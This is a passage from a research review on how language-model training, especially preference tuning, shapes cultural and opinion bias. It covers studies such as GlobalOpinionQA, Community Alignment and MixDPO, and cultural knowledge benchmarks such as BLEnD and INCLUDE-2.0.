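When Liu and colleagues reworded questions covered in training, every method amplified the imbalance, so the models' answers matched the larger group's more often than the training data did. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and stronger after SFT alone or when DPO came last. SFT has no reward model and no KL penalty, so the derivation above cannot be the whole explanation. The effect remained when the researchers used each model's full probabilities, so it did not come from counting only the most likely answer.

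The models shifted less towards the larger group on questions that the training had not covered, and the imbalance did not grow. Reasoning before answering also helped by keeping the models close to the proportions in the data. This is encouraging for newer models that reason by default, but the test used multiple-choice questions, and the results may differ for open-ended requests such as advice about a family dinner.

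### Opinions, dialects and languages before and after alignment

In the first large international comparison, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a finished Anthropic model. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, and compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the human feedback used to train the model came from North Americans.

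One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. A common view had almost vanished, even though many Americans held it. (Zhang and colleagues later found that the answers of 21 models varied much less than people's preferences.)

Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF tend to spread probability less evenly across answers than pretrained models do. But they were surprised to find that varying the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions their model matched. RLHF may therefore have narrowed the model's range of answers without changing which countries' opinions those answers most resembled.

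Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after alignment (SFT and preference tuning together). They tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, along with four chat models built on them and three intermediate versions that had been through SFT only.

For opinions, they used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more closely the models agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries. A negative number means the model agreed more with people in the other country.

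| Compared with | Llama 2 before alignment | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar trends, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. These results only compare agreement between countries, so they don't show that agreement with Jordanians fell. It may have risen less than agreement with Americans did.

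The dialect test asked models to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives another hints about the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before alignment, the Llama model was right about 5% of the time and the Mistral model about 8%, with differences of only about 1 percentage point between dialects. After alignment, the Mistral-based models improved in every dialect, but the gap between dialects grew to as much as 17.1 points.

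Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the scores much more than the preference tuning that followed it. In one Mistral model, SFT added 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning significantly raised the American English score in the chat model Zephyr, but changed no scores significantly in Starling, another chat model.

In other languages, alignment often helped. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages on two tasks, a multiple-choice reading test and a task where models had to find the answer to a question in a passage. On the reading test, scores rose in most languages and did not fall significantly in any. On the passage task, two of the chat models, Tülu and Starling, improved in most languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine. Every model's Bengali score fell, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

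The mix of languages in the SFT data explains part of this pattern. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant. Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English. Ryan and colleagues attribute the fall in Bengali to Tülu's having only 71 Bengali examples out of roughly 1.3 million. But a shortage of examples doesn't always do harm, since Tülu improved on the reading test in all nine languages, including Bengali.

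A final experiment used questions that preference data seldom cover, such as which country has the best flag. For 554 such questions from Reddit, Starling's reward model scored answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of the countries had a correlation of 0.93 with how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 poll. The language model tuned with those rewards did not adopt this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of its Mistral base model. A biased reward model may therefore have little effect on subjects that never come up during tuning.

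These results date from 2024 and concern small models released in 2023. They tell us little about the effect of human annotators, because three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, but Meta did not release the version between SFT and preference tuning, so its opinion shifts in the table could have come from either stage.

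### What newer models choose by default

If a model's bias came mainly from English-speaking annotators, improving its ability in other languages might not remove it. Rystrøm and colleagues examined this in six models from Google and OpenAI. They chose Danish and Dutch partly because each is spoken mainly in one country. They reasoned that a model's answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if its values come from pretraining text, and American opinion if they come from tuning that is mostly in English.

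The results were inconclusive. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local opinion in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The prediction is also not clear-cut, because pretraining text is mostly English and could produce American answers in any language.

Among OpenAI's models, those better at Dutch tended to have worse value alignment. Across both companies' models, consistency predicted alignment better than language ability did. Many models gave different opinions when asked about the same topic again, and a model with unstable opinions cannot closely match those of any population. The best alignment scores were around 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match.

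*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) examined everyday choices instead of opinions. Its 304 questions about food, family and leisure each had four options drawn from different cultures. Every option was a normal choice somewhere, so none was wrong. Six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, chose between them. The table gives each culture's share of the choices, averaged over the models and corrected for how often its options appeared. An even split among the 12 cultures would give each 8.3%.

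| Culture | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.2% |
| United States | 17.0% |
| China | 9.8% |
| South Korea | 9.7% |
| Spain | 9.1% |
| Indonesia | 7.4% |
| Greece | 7.1% |
| West Java | 5.6% |
| Algeria | 5.5% |
| Assam | 4.7% |
| Ethiopia | 3.0% |
| Northern Nigeria | 3.0% |

The questions were in English and gave no hint of who was asking, so a British or American answer might be a reasonable guess. But the models often failed even when the researchers named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate answer, which is harder to excuse. With those instructions, they picked the matching option between 50% and 66% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For Northern Nigeria, they missed it 59% of the time.

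These instructions helped well-represented cultures more than others. The gap between four favoured cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and China) and the three least favoured widened in every model, growing from 11 to 18 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short fact about each option barely changed the overall pattern. Arora and colleagues attribute the bias to imbalanced training data, which is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so they cannot say at which stage it arose.

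### Which stage of training is responsible?

Some of the bias exists before preference tuning begins. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected 58,086 names of Arab and Western people, places, foods and other things, and short texts the names could appear in. They asked models to pick out the name from the same text in Arabic and in English.

In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English, it found 99% of Arab places and almost 100% of Western ones. Since the model recognised nearly all the Arab places in English, ignorance of Arab culture can't explain most of the gap in Arabic.

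This is partly because many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". Western names such as *lasagna* have no second meaning when written in Arabic letters. The largest models found close to 90% of common Arab places whose names had one meaning, but about 70% of those with several. Other languages written in Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is also the Persian word for "weight".

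More text does not necessarily solve this problem. Models did best on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web collection, and worse on those that appeared more than a million times, many of which were also common words. They also did worse when their tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, kept an Arab name as a single piece, because that piece then stood for both the name and an ordinary word.

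The same gap appeared in XLM-R, an older model that never went through preference tuning. After it was trained to recognise names, in Arabic it scored 64 out of 100 on Arab places and 91 on Western ones. Preference tuning cannot have caused that difference. But recognising place names is a narrow skill, and these results don't show where a model's answers about manners come from.

Two studies of other biases also suggest that bias comes mainly from pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed social biases through more than 780 saved versions of models and found that the biases appeared very early in pretraining and stayed mostly stable afterwards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining also had more influence than instruction tuning on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. These findings may not apply to opinions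 or norms, which later training may change more easily.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied opinions directly but did not examine pretraining. They trained Llama and Qwen models and tested checkpoints on 550 questions adapted from PRISM, on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration after training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, although neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions.

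Preference tuning on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed much less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in length or style. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but some were larger, such as SimPO's 0.27 increase in the probability of a supportive answer on climate change.

The researchers then made 9,453 synthetic pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly reinforced positions the model already favoured after SFT, but moved it only partway towards positions it did not favour. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, barely changed the model at its usual settings and changed it more when the KL penalty was weaker, as the derivation predicts. General preference data may therefore affect a minority's opinions less than the plate example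 suggests, because few of the pairs contrast one group's view with another's.

Later training also does not always push models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions when a cultural norm conflicted with a person's own preference. The tuned DeepSeek and Mistral models followed the norm more often, while the tuned Llama and Qwen models gave more weight to personal preference.

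Claims about what causes cultural bias are weaker when they rest only on finished models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets an odd result for Qwen as a sign that RLHF amplified the model's bias, but does not run a controlled test. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) questions whether training data explain the apparent Western bias. The models it tested were close to Western populations whether their developers were American, European or Chinese, and an Arabic-focused model did not move towards Arab values. The paper suggests that the ten-question English survey may be partly responsible.

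Researchers need to compare the same model immediately before and after preference tuning to isolate its effect. The main studies differ in how close they come to this comparison.

| Study | What it compares | Can it isolate preference tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | One model with different amounts of RLHF | Partly, for that model |
| Ryan and colleagues | Released models before and after each stage | Yes for three chat models, but not for Llama 2 Chat |
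| Naous and Xu | Arabic and English versions of the same texts | No, but it finds bias in models that never had preference tuning |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Finished models in four languages | No |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Checkpoints during SFT and preference tuning | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues | Finished models | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Models trained on different mixtures of opinion | Yes, for groups within the United States |

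None of these studies varies only the share of annotators from each country, which would be the most direct test of how preference tuning affects a culture missing from its data.

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can undo a bias, again with American groups. They started with Llama models that favoured one party to different degrees. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought every model back to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed data with a clear majority of the other party's answers to reach equal agreement. Some models trained with GRPO could not return to equal agreement with any mixture. If the same holds for cultures, adding a group's preference pairs in proportion to its population would not be enough to restore an answer that earlier training had suppressed.

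## Can preference data capture disagreement within a country?

People who share a nationality often disagree about what makes a good answer. Preference data can record this disagreement only if annotators see candidate answers that differ on the disputed point, and usually the answers don't. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) demonstrated the problem with a survey of 15,000 people and training experiments, then built the Community Alignment dataset to correct it.

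### A survey in five countries

The researchers compared people's values with those in models' answers using two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in responses to the World Values Survey.

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | Religion, family ties, respect for authority, national pride | Reason, individual autonomy, acceptance of social change |
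| Survival or self-expression | Economic and physical security, with little trust in outsiders | Diversity, gender equality, the environment, a say in decisions |

A trial with about 200 people per country suggested that these two dimensions divided people's preferences more than individualism or views on gender roles did. The two dimensions became the basis for 70% of the main survey's 60 prompts. The prompts were everyday requests, such as asking how to get over stage fright or what to buy a five-year-old niece.

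The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts, with four short answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Participants read the prompts and answers in their country's language, except in India, where half read them in Hindi and half in English.

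Zhang and colleagues gave a chosen answer 1 point if it was secular-rational, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional, then averaged each person's points. They scored the other dimension the same way, with self-expression worth 1. In every country the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. The five countries' distributions also looked much alike, although Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for separating countries.

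The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned to either side of the balanced answer. GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose leaning was already known. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

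The 41% figure probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is. It leaves out all cases where people chose Llama's default answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. People choosing at random would have picked the default 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these cases, since the default usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, which gave those values two of the four options. But the excluded choices also show that many people, especially Americans, were content with the default answer.

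The exclusion also means that each person's score is based on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an American who chose the default at the average rate would have had five or six usable choices, or about three per score. Averages of so few choices vary a good deal by chance. Each model's score averaged its answers to all the prompts, so the models would have looked more uniform than the people even if the two groups' underlying preferences had been equally varied.

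### Answers that annotators never see

The survey's more important result for data collection doesn't depend on those scores. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the dataset records that choice as a preference for secular comfort.

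Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling several independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the everyday prompts, 15% of the four-answer sets included at least one traditional answer and 30% included at least one survival-oriented answer.

If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, the chance would be about 4% per answer, because $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$. An annotator would then need to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. More random sampling did not reliably help, since it varies the wording of answers more than the values they express.

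Negatively correlated sampling gets more variety from the same number of answers. The researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" in a single prompt, instead of requesting each one separately. The model writes them one after another, so it can avoid repeating a position from an earlier answer. Although the prompt names no values, it raised coverage to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones.

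One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested talking through the task, another proposed working on it for five minutes first, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. An annotator's choice among the second set reveals something about their attitude to work.

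### What the training experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied candidate answers improve training, using opening prompts from PRISM, whose conversations focus on values and controversy. They compared three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama alone. For each of the four values, they tried to make two Llama models express it more, either by showing them ten examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning them.

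GPT-4o labelled these training data without human involvement, marking the answer that best expressed the target value. It later judged whether the trained model expressed that value more than the original model did, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table shows the results for the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, after SFT and then DPO.

| Target value | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively-correlated answers from one model |
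|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Fine-tuning with negatively correlated answers gave win rates of about 70% or higher in 18 of 24 cases across both models and all three methods (SFT, DPO and GRPO). The other six win rates were between 55% and 64%, all for secular-rational or self-expression values. The original models already expressed those values, which left less room for change. Putting examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning. With negatively correlated examples, the smaller model's win rate for survival values was only 43%, compared with 49% with PRISM's answers.

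Using the same judge for labelling and testing is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the candidate answers. If a model can't learn even the judge's preferences from a dataset, the data must lack the necessary contrasts. But the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would prefer the "traditional" model. Part of the gain may also be superficial. After training on the varied answers, one model aimed at secular-rational values began its reply about organic food with "From a scientific perspective", a phrase that could sway the judge by itself.

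### The Community Alignment dataset

For the dataset itself, Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama not to announce a perspective in this way. Annotators chose among four answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three were negatively correlated and the fourth was Llama's default. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated.

The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five survey countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For 44% of comparisons, they wrote why they preferred an answer. These reasons can show whether annotators chose an answer for its values, length or style.

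In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so when two participants chose different kinds of answer, researchers can't tell whether the difference came from the people or the prompts. Community Alignment also has more data on each person, with a median of 67 comparisons against 19 in PRISM.

The shared prompts avoid the subjects on which people are perhaps most divided. The researchers instructed Llama, which drafted these prompts, to exclude politics, health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but other people would rarely have judged the same answers.

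The annotators are also less representative than the survey's participants. In India 69% were men, and in France half had at least some postgraduate education. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched their countries by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. All annotators had to read instructions and write their reasons in English, which excluded a large part of the population in Brazil and India.

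### Should annotators report the local consensus or their own view?

Community Alignment told annotators to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what others might value, which invites people to disagree. Guo and colleagues told CARE's annotators that their work would improve models' cultural awareness, which encourages them to give the answer their compatriots would accept. They also excluded highly controversial questions.

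The case for consensus is strongest when a question has a locally correct answer. Someone who asks how to behave at a Chinese funeral wants to know what the other mourners will expect, so one annotator's dislike of a funeral custom is of little use to them.

Anthropologists have a formal method for finding such answers when they don't know them in advance, called Cultural Consensus Theory. As *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) explains, it begins with the correlation between each pair of people's answers to a questionnaire. From these correlations it estimates a "competence" score for each person, which is high for people whose answers follow the pattern the group shares. The consensus answer to a question is an average weighted by competence:

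$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{ni}}{\sum_n c_n}$$

Here $R_{ni}$ is person $n$'s answer to question $i$, and $c_n$ is their competence. Suppose three people with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 answer yes, yes and no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the consensus is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85, whereas a plain average would be 0.67. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) recommends the theory when researchers have few respondents, who may not all know the culture equally well, as is the case for projects like CARE.

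The method's weakness is that it uses agreement among respondents as a measure of competence. If most respondents come from the north of a country and a few from the south, the southerners may score low for describing their own customs correctly. Some methods of training reward models carry a similar risk when they give less weight to judgments that differ from the rest.

*Whose Norms?* includes a study of 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They read about situations in which a person's wishes conflicted with a local norm, such as a guest in India who wants to start eating before the host. For each one, they said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Agreement was lowest when the situation took place in the participant's own country, which supports recording the spread of answers within a country.

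A likely reason is that people know the exceptions to their own customs but judge foreign ones by a simple rule. Outsiders may therefore agree with each other more than natives do. But the study probably exaggerates disagreement about norms in general, because every situation contained a conflict and offered only two ways to resolve it. Few people would disagree about the chopsticks example, which involves no such conflict.

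The models in *Whose Norms?* could often pick the majority's choice, but they were poor at identifying which situations divided people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and the participants' was 0.24. Someone who asked such a model for advice might get a confident rule where locals would say it depends on the family.

Discarding disagreement can also make training less effective. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related subjects. Participants gave different ratings to the same answer about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models to be less toxic, testing five ways of handling these disagreements.

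| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement removed most of the data, so the last result is less striking than it looks. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both reduce an answer's ratings to one value. Averaging worked better, perhaps because an objection from one rater in three lowers the average but doesn't change the majority vote. This supports giving dissenting ratings some weight, but not necessarily keeping each group's view separate, because an average doesn't show who disagreed. People also agree that less toxicity is better, whereas there is no such agreement about which of two wedding customs is better.

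Whether to collect the consensus answer or the range of answers depends on the question. Consensus suits questions about entities, literacy and widely shared commonsense, where a dissenting annotator is often mistaken. The range is better for opinions and for norms that people follow selectively, because a well-informed local explaining these to a visitor would mention the disagreement.

### Is nationality a good stand-in for culture?

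Both approaches require choosing whose consensus or spread to record, and most projects define the group by language or country. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture and language technology, found that 72.8% of the papers it covers use language as the main stand-in for culture, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use something else.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) review 20 benchmarks and criticise the habit of treating a country, region or language as one culture. One benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treats Arabic as equivalent to Middle Eastern culture. They argue that national borders are the results of politics and often enclose several ethnic, religious and linguistic communities. They also object to benchmarks that treat a majority vote as the truth, and recommend recording where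 members of a community disagree and letting them say which disagreements matter.

The usual defence of grouping people by country is practical. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses countries because the available datasets do, and acknowledges that this hides differences within each country. Its method would work equally well with regions or communities if someone collected the data.

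There is also evidence that country matters. In *Whose Norms?*, the country where a situation took place predicted people's choices better than any other factor measured, while age and gender had no significant effect. The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their five countries looked alike comes from the studies asking about different things. *Whose Norms?* covered customs such as tipping, which vary by country. Zhang and colleagues covered preferences such as whether a reply to a procrastinator should be brisk or soothing, which vary from person to person and are hard to predict from nationality.

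Country is thus a more useful label for a situation than for an annotator. A dataset could record where a custom applies and, separately, each annotator's religion, where they grew up and whether they live in a city or a village. AlKhamissi and colleagues would also keep the national category, as "one layer among many". But each added layer divides an already small pool of judgments. If a researcher split CARE's 644 Arabic training questions evenly among the 22 Arab League countries, each would have about 29.

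### Keeping disagreement during training

Collecting varied judgments does not ensure that a model will reflect them. Standard DPO uses the same value of $\beta$ for every pair, which amounts to assuming that all annotators hold their preferences with equal strength. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the fixed value with a range of values whose distribution the model learns during training:

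$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big], \quad \text{where } \Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

The log-ratio $h$ is the same as in the DPO loss, and $\mathbb{E}_{\beta}$ means the average over the possible values of $\beta$. Suppose the model strongly favours the answer an annotator rejected, so $\Delta$ is −30. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the loss is 3.05. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, so its average is still 0.1, the loss is 1.72. The method allows for the possibility that the annotator had only a slight preference, so a single pair that contradicts the others has less influence.

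Imai and colleagues tested two versions of MixDPO on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the tuned model's answer over the same model's answer before preference tuning.

| Training data | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal version | MixDPO, gamma version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
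| Community Alignment (English only) | Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment (English only) | Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version of MixDPO matched or beat DPO in every comparison, although most of its gains were small. The gamma version gained most on PRISM but did much worse than DPO on HH-RLHF. With Community Alignment, every method left Pythia worse than it was before preference tuning. On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the margin by which Pythia favoured people's preferred answers, averaged with equal weight for each demographic group, so the improvement did not come only from the largest groups.

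The spread of the learned $\beta$ was generally lowest for HH-RLHF and highest for Community Alignment. Researchers could use this spread as a rough measure of how varied a dataset's judgments are, without knowing anything about the annotators.

But MixDPO represents how strongly people prefer an answer, not whether some prefer the opposite one. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters in the dinner-plate example, where choices split 90 to 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's loss on these choices is lowest when $\Delta$ for the majority's answer is about 22. With $\beta$ split evenly between 0.02 and 0.18, the loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is about 69, because the average of $\sigma(1.4)$ and $\sigma(12.5)$ is 0.9. If training ran to this point, the minority's answer would be even less likely than under DPO. Any spread of $\beta$ values around the same average raises the optimal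 $\Delta$.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. Avoiding this requires knowing whose preference each pair records. One approach that AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend is to model each annotator's judgments separately, but this requires more information about annotators than most datasets provide. Community Alignment suits this approach better than most datasets because it links dozens of choices to each person.

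A single answer can describe the disagreement for some questions, such as CARE's question about whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. Two annotators can recognise that "some do; many do not" is fairer than a plain yes, but they can't tell whether "many" means 40% or 80% of the country. Measuring that would take a representative survey like the one Zhang and colleagues commissioned from YouGov.

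## How is cultural awareness measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Researchers test models on culture in three main ways. They ask a model questions with known answers, compare its answers to opinion questions with survey results, or use a judge model (another language model) to score the tested model's writing.

| Kind of test | Sample item | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
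| Knowledge questions | When do people in a given region usually have dinner? | Missing or wrong facts about a culture | How well a model applies a fact in a longer answer |
| Opinion surveys | Do you agree that one of the main goals in life is to make your parents proud? | How closely stated opinions match a population's | Knowledge of customs, and behaviour outside the questionnaire |
| Graded free text | What colour is the bride's dress at a Chinese wedding? | Errors of explanation, tone and nuance | Errors that the judge model shares |

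### Knowledge tests

*BLEnD* (2024) tests everyday knowledge in 13 languages and 16 countries and regions. Native speakers wrote questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays. People from each place then answered them from their own experience, without search engines or language models.

In the short-answer version, a model must give an answer that locals gave. In the multiple-choice version, it picks from four answers, each from a different country, and the correct one is the answer most locals gave. Multiple choice is easier, since a model asked what snack local schoolchildren eat may be able to rule out the three foreign snacks without knowing the answer.

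*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and culture. It requires short answers to match the locals' wording, apart from details such as accents and word endings, because answers with similar meanings can differ culturally, such as "croissant" and "cake" for breakfast. The drawback is that a correct answer in unexpected words scores nothing.

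OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, ranging from 31% for Morocco in Arabic to 85% for Singapore in English. It scored 60% on Ireland in English and 41% in Irish, so apparent ignorance of a culture may partly be difficulty with its language. Ousidhoum and colleagues based their main results on new questions because some models may have been trained on the original ones, which have been public since 2024.

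Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) instead collected multiple-choice exam questions in 44 languages from 52 countries for *INCLUDE*. Using questions whose answers examiners have already settled avoids many disputes, but exams rarely cover everyday customs such as when people have dinner.

*CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 English questions on 17 topics, and people checked every one. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 61.4%. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, report a human score of 92.4%. They also note that models often failed on questions with several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use.

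### How much room do frontier models have left?

The newest broad results come from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The table shows the models' accuracy on the questions in their original language. Gemma 4 31B was the best of the models that anyone can download.

| What the question asks about | Examples | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 4 31B |
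|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that are the same everywhere | Mathematics, physical laws | 81.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Rules and views that differ by country | Speed limits, voting ages | 77.7% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
| Widely documented facts about a place | Major historical events | 86.4% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Facts found mainly in local sources | Folk practices, traditional instruments | 75.2% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 57.0% |
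| All questions | | 79.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 67.3% |

The best model still misses a fifth of all questions and a quarter of those that depend on local sources. Random guessing would get 25% right.

Much of the remaining error has little to do with culture, because the models also miss about a fifth of the questions whose answers are the same everywhere. Gemini scores only 6 percentage points lower on facts from local sources than on these universal questions, and Claude scores 10 points lower. These gaps are approximate, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into the four types and its labels matched people's 76% of the time.

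The companies have since released newer models, and Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with little reasoning, so today's best scores are probably higher.

A test of behaviour gives similar results. ArabPref includes 992 multiple-choice questions, each in English and Arabic, about what to do in a particular Arab country. The wrong options include the opposite behaviour and customs from other Arab countries. Liang and colleagues found that the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 80.5% in English and 76.5% in Arabic, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 79.2% and 75.9%.

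### Questions that don't name the country

Branco and colleagues argue that many cultural tests distinguish poorly between models. Some use questions about famous artworks, novelists and Nobel laureates, which websites document well. The researchers criticise *BLEnD* because its questions about what people in a country generally do invite clichés, and because it reuses the same questions everywhere. One item is about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

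They also object that most tests name the country, which users seldom do when they write to a chatbot from their own country. Nine students therefore wrote questions in Portuguese about Portugal without naming it, and a separate team checked them. Each question had to be one that anyone who grew up there could answer, and preferably one that ChatGPT got wrong. Examples in the guidelines include who the first king was and which town is the capital of stone soup.

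The finished test has 327 questions. For comparison, the researchers made a Portuguese version of *BLEnD* with 232 questions. They ran both tests twice, and the second time they instructed the models to assume a Portuguese context. The table includes Gervásio, a version of Llama with extra training for European Portuguese.

| Model | New test | New test with the instruction | *BLEnD* in Portuguese | *BLEnD* in Portuguese with the instruction |
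|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 78% | 55% | 55% |
| Gervásio 70B | 40% | 61% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 70B | 26% | 63% | 50% | 51% |

Gemini evidently had the knowledge to answer most of the questions but didn't treat them as being about Portugal. Gervásio beat the original Llama without the instruction but scored slightly lower than Llama when both were given it. The extra training seems to have done more to make Gervásio treat questions as being about Portugal than to add facts about the country.

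Whether a model should make that assumption is debatable. Portugal became a republic in 1910 and Brazil in 1889, so a question in Portuguese about when the republic began has two reasonable answers. Brazil also has about 20 times as many people as Portugal. The guidelines call for vocabulary used in Portugal, but a short question may contain no word that differs between the two countries.

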